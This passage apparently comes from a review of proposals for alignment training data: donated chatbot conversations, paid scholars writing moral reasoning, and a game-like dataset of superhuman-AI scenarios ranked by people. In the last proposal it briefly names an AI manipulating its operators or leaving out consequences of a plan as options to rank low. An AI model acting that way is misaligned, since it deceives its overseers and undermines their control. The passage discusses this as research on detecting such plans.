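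Donation can also stop easily. ShareGPT, an earlier project of this kind, collected over 400,000 ChatGPT conversations and published 90,000 of them before it shut down its interface. If enough people keep taking part, continuing donation is the best of the three proposals for studying how people's requests and preferences change. It adds little expert knowledge, and ratings are optional.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, a short LessWrong post, proposes paying scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard questions. The post also suggests recording long chats in which people with different ethical positions play the assistant, because talking is quicker than writing essays. The author's complaint about machine-written documents is that they are less varied than real human writing.

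The post gives no budget but suggests two gigabytes of text or more. At six characters a word, that is about 330 million words. Writing them at 1,000 finished words an hour would take a scholar 330,000 hours, or roughly 165 years of full-time work, and cost about $16 million at $50 an hour. A leading AI company could afford that, but few universities could. LIMA's success with 1,000 examples suggests that a far smaller collection would be worth trying first. The proposal suits research on moral reasoning, where crowdworkers' quick choices give little information about why one answer is better. The project would still need a way to handle disagreements among scholars.

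The LessWrong post *Idea* looks further ahead, to models that can do things no person can. It points out that existing preference data assumes an assistant of limited ability, and proposes a dataset of situations in which a very capable AI could act in several ways. People would rank the options. Good options include explaining a plan's consequences and warning about flaws in the model's own alignment, while bad ones include leaving out a consequence or manipulating the operators. Because the work could be dull, the post suggests turning it into a game in which players choose the AI's actions and a "quest master" describes what happens next.

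A commenter who worked on such datasets at OpenAI advised starting with a tiny version, switching early to paid labellers, and collecting only data that researchers would use right away. Another commenter argued that people imagining a superhuman AI can only write situations and answers that people can think of, so the model would have to generalise to situations nobody had foreseen. There is a similar gap between OpenAssistant's conversations and an agent's work, and more ambitious scenarios would narrow it but not close it. Such a dataset would be most useful as an early test of whether a model recognises deceptive or manipulative plans when people describe them.
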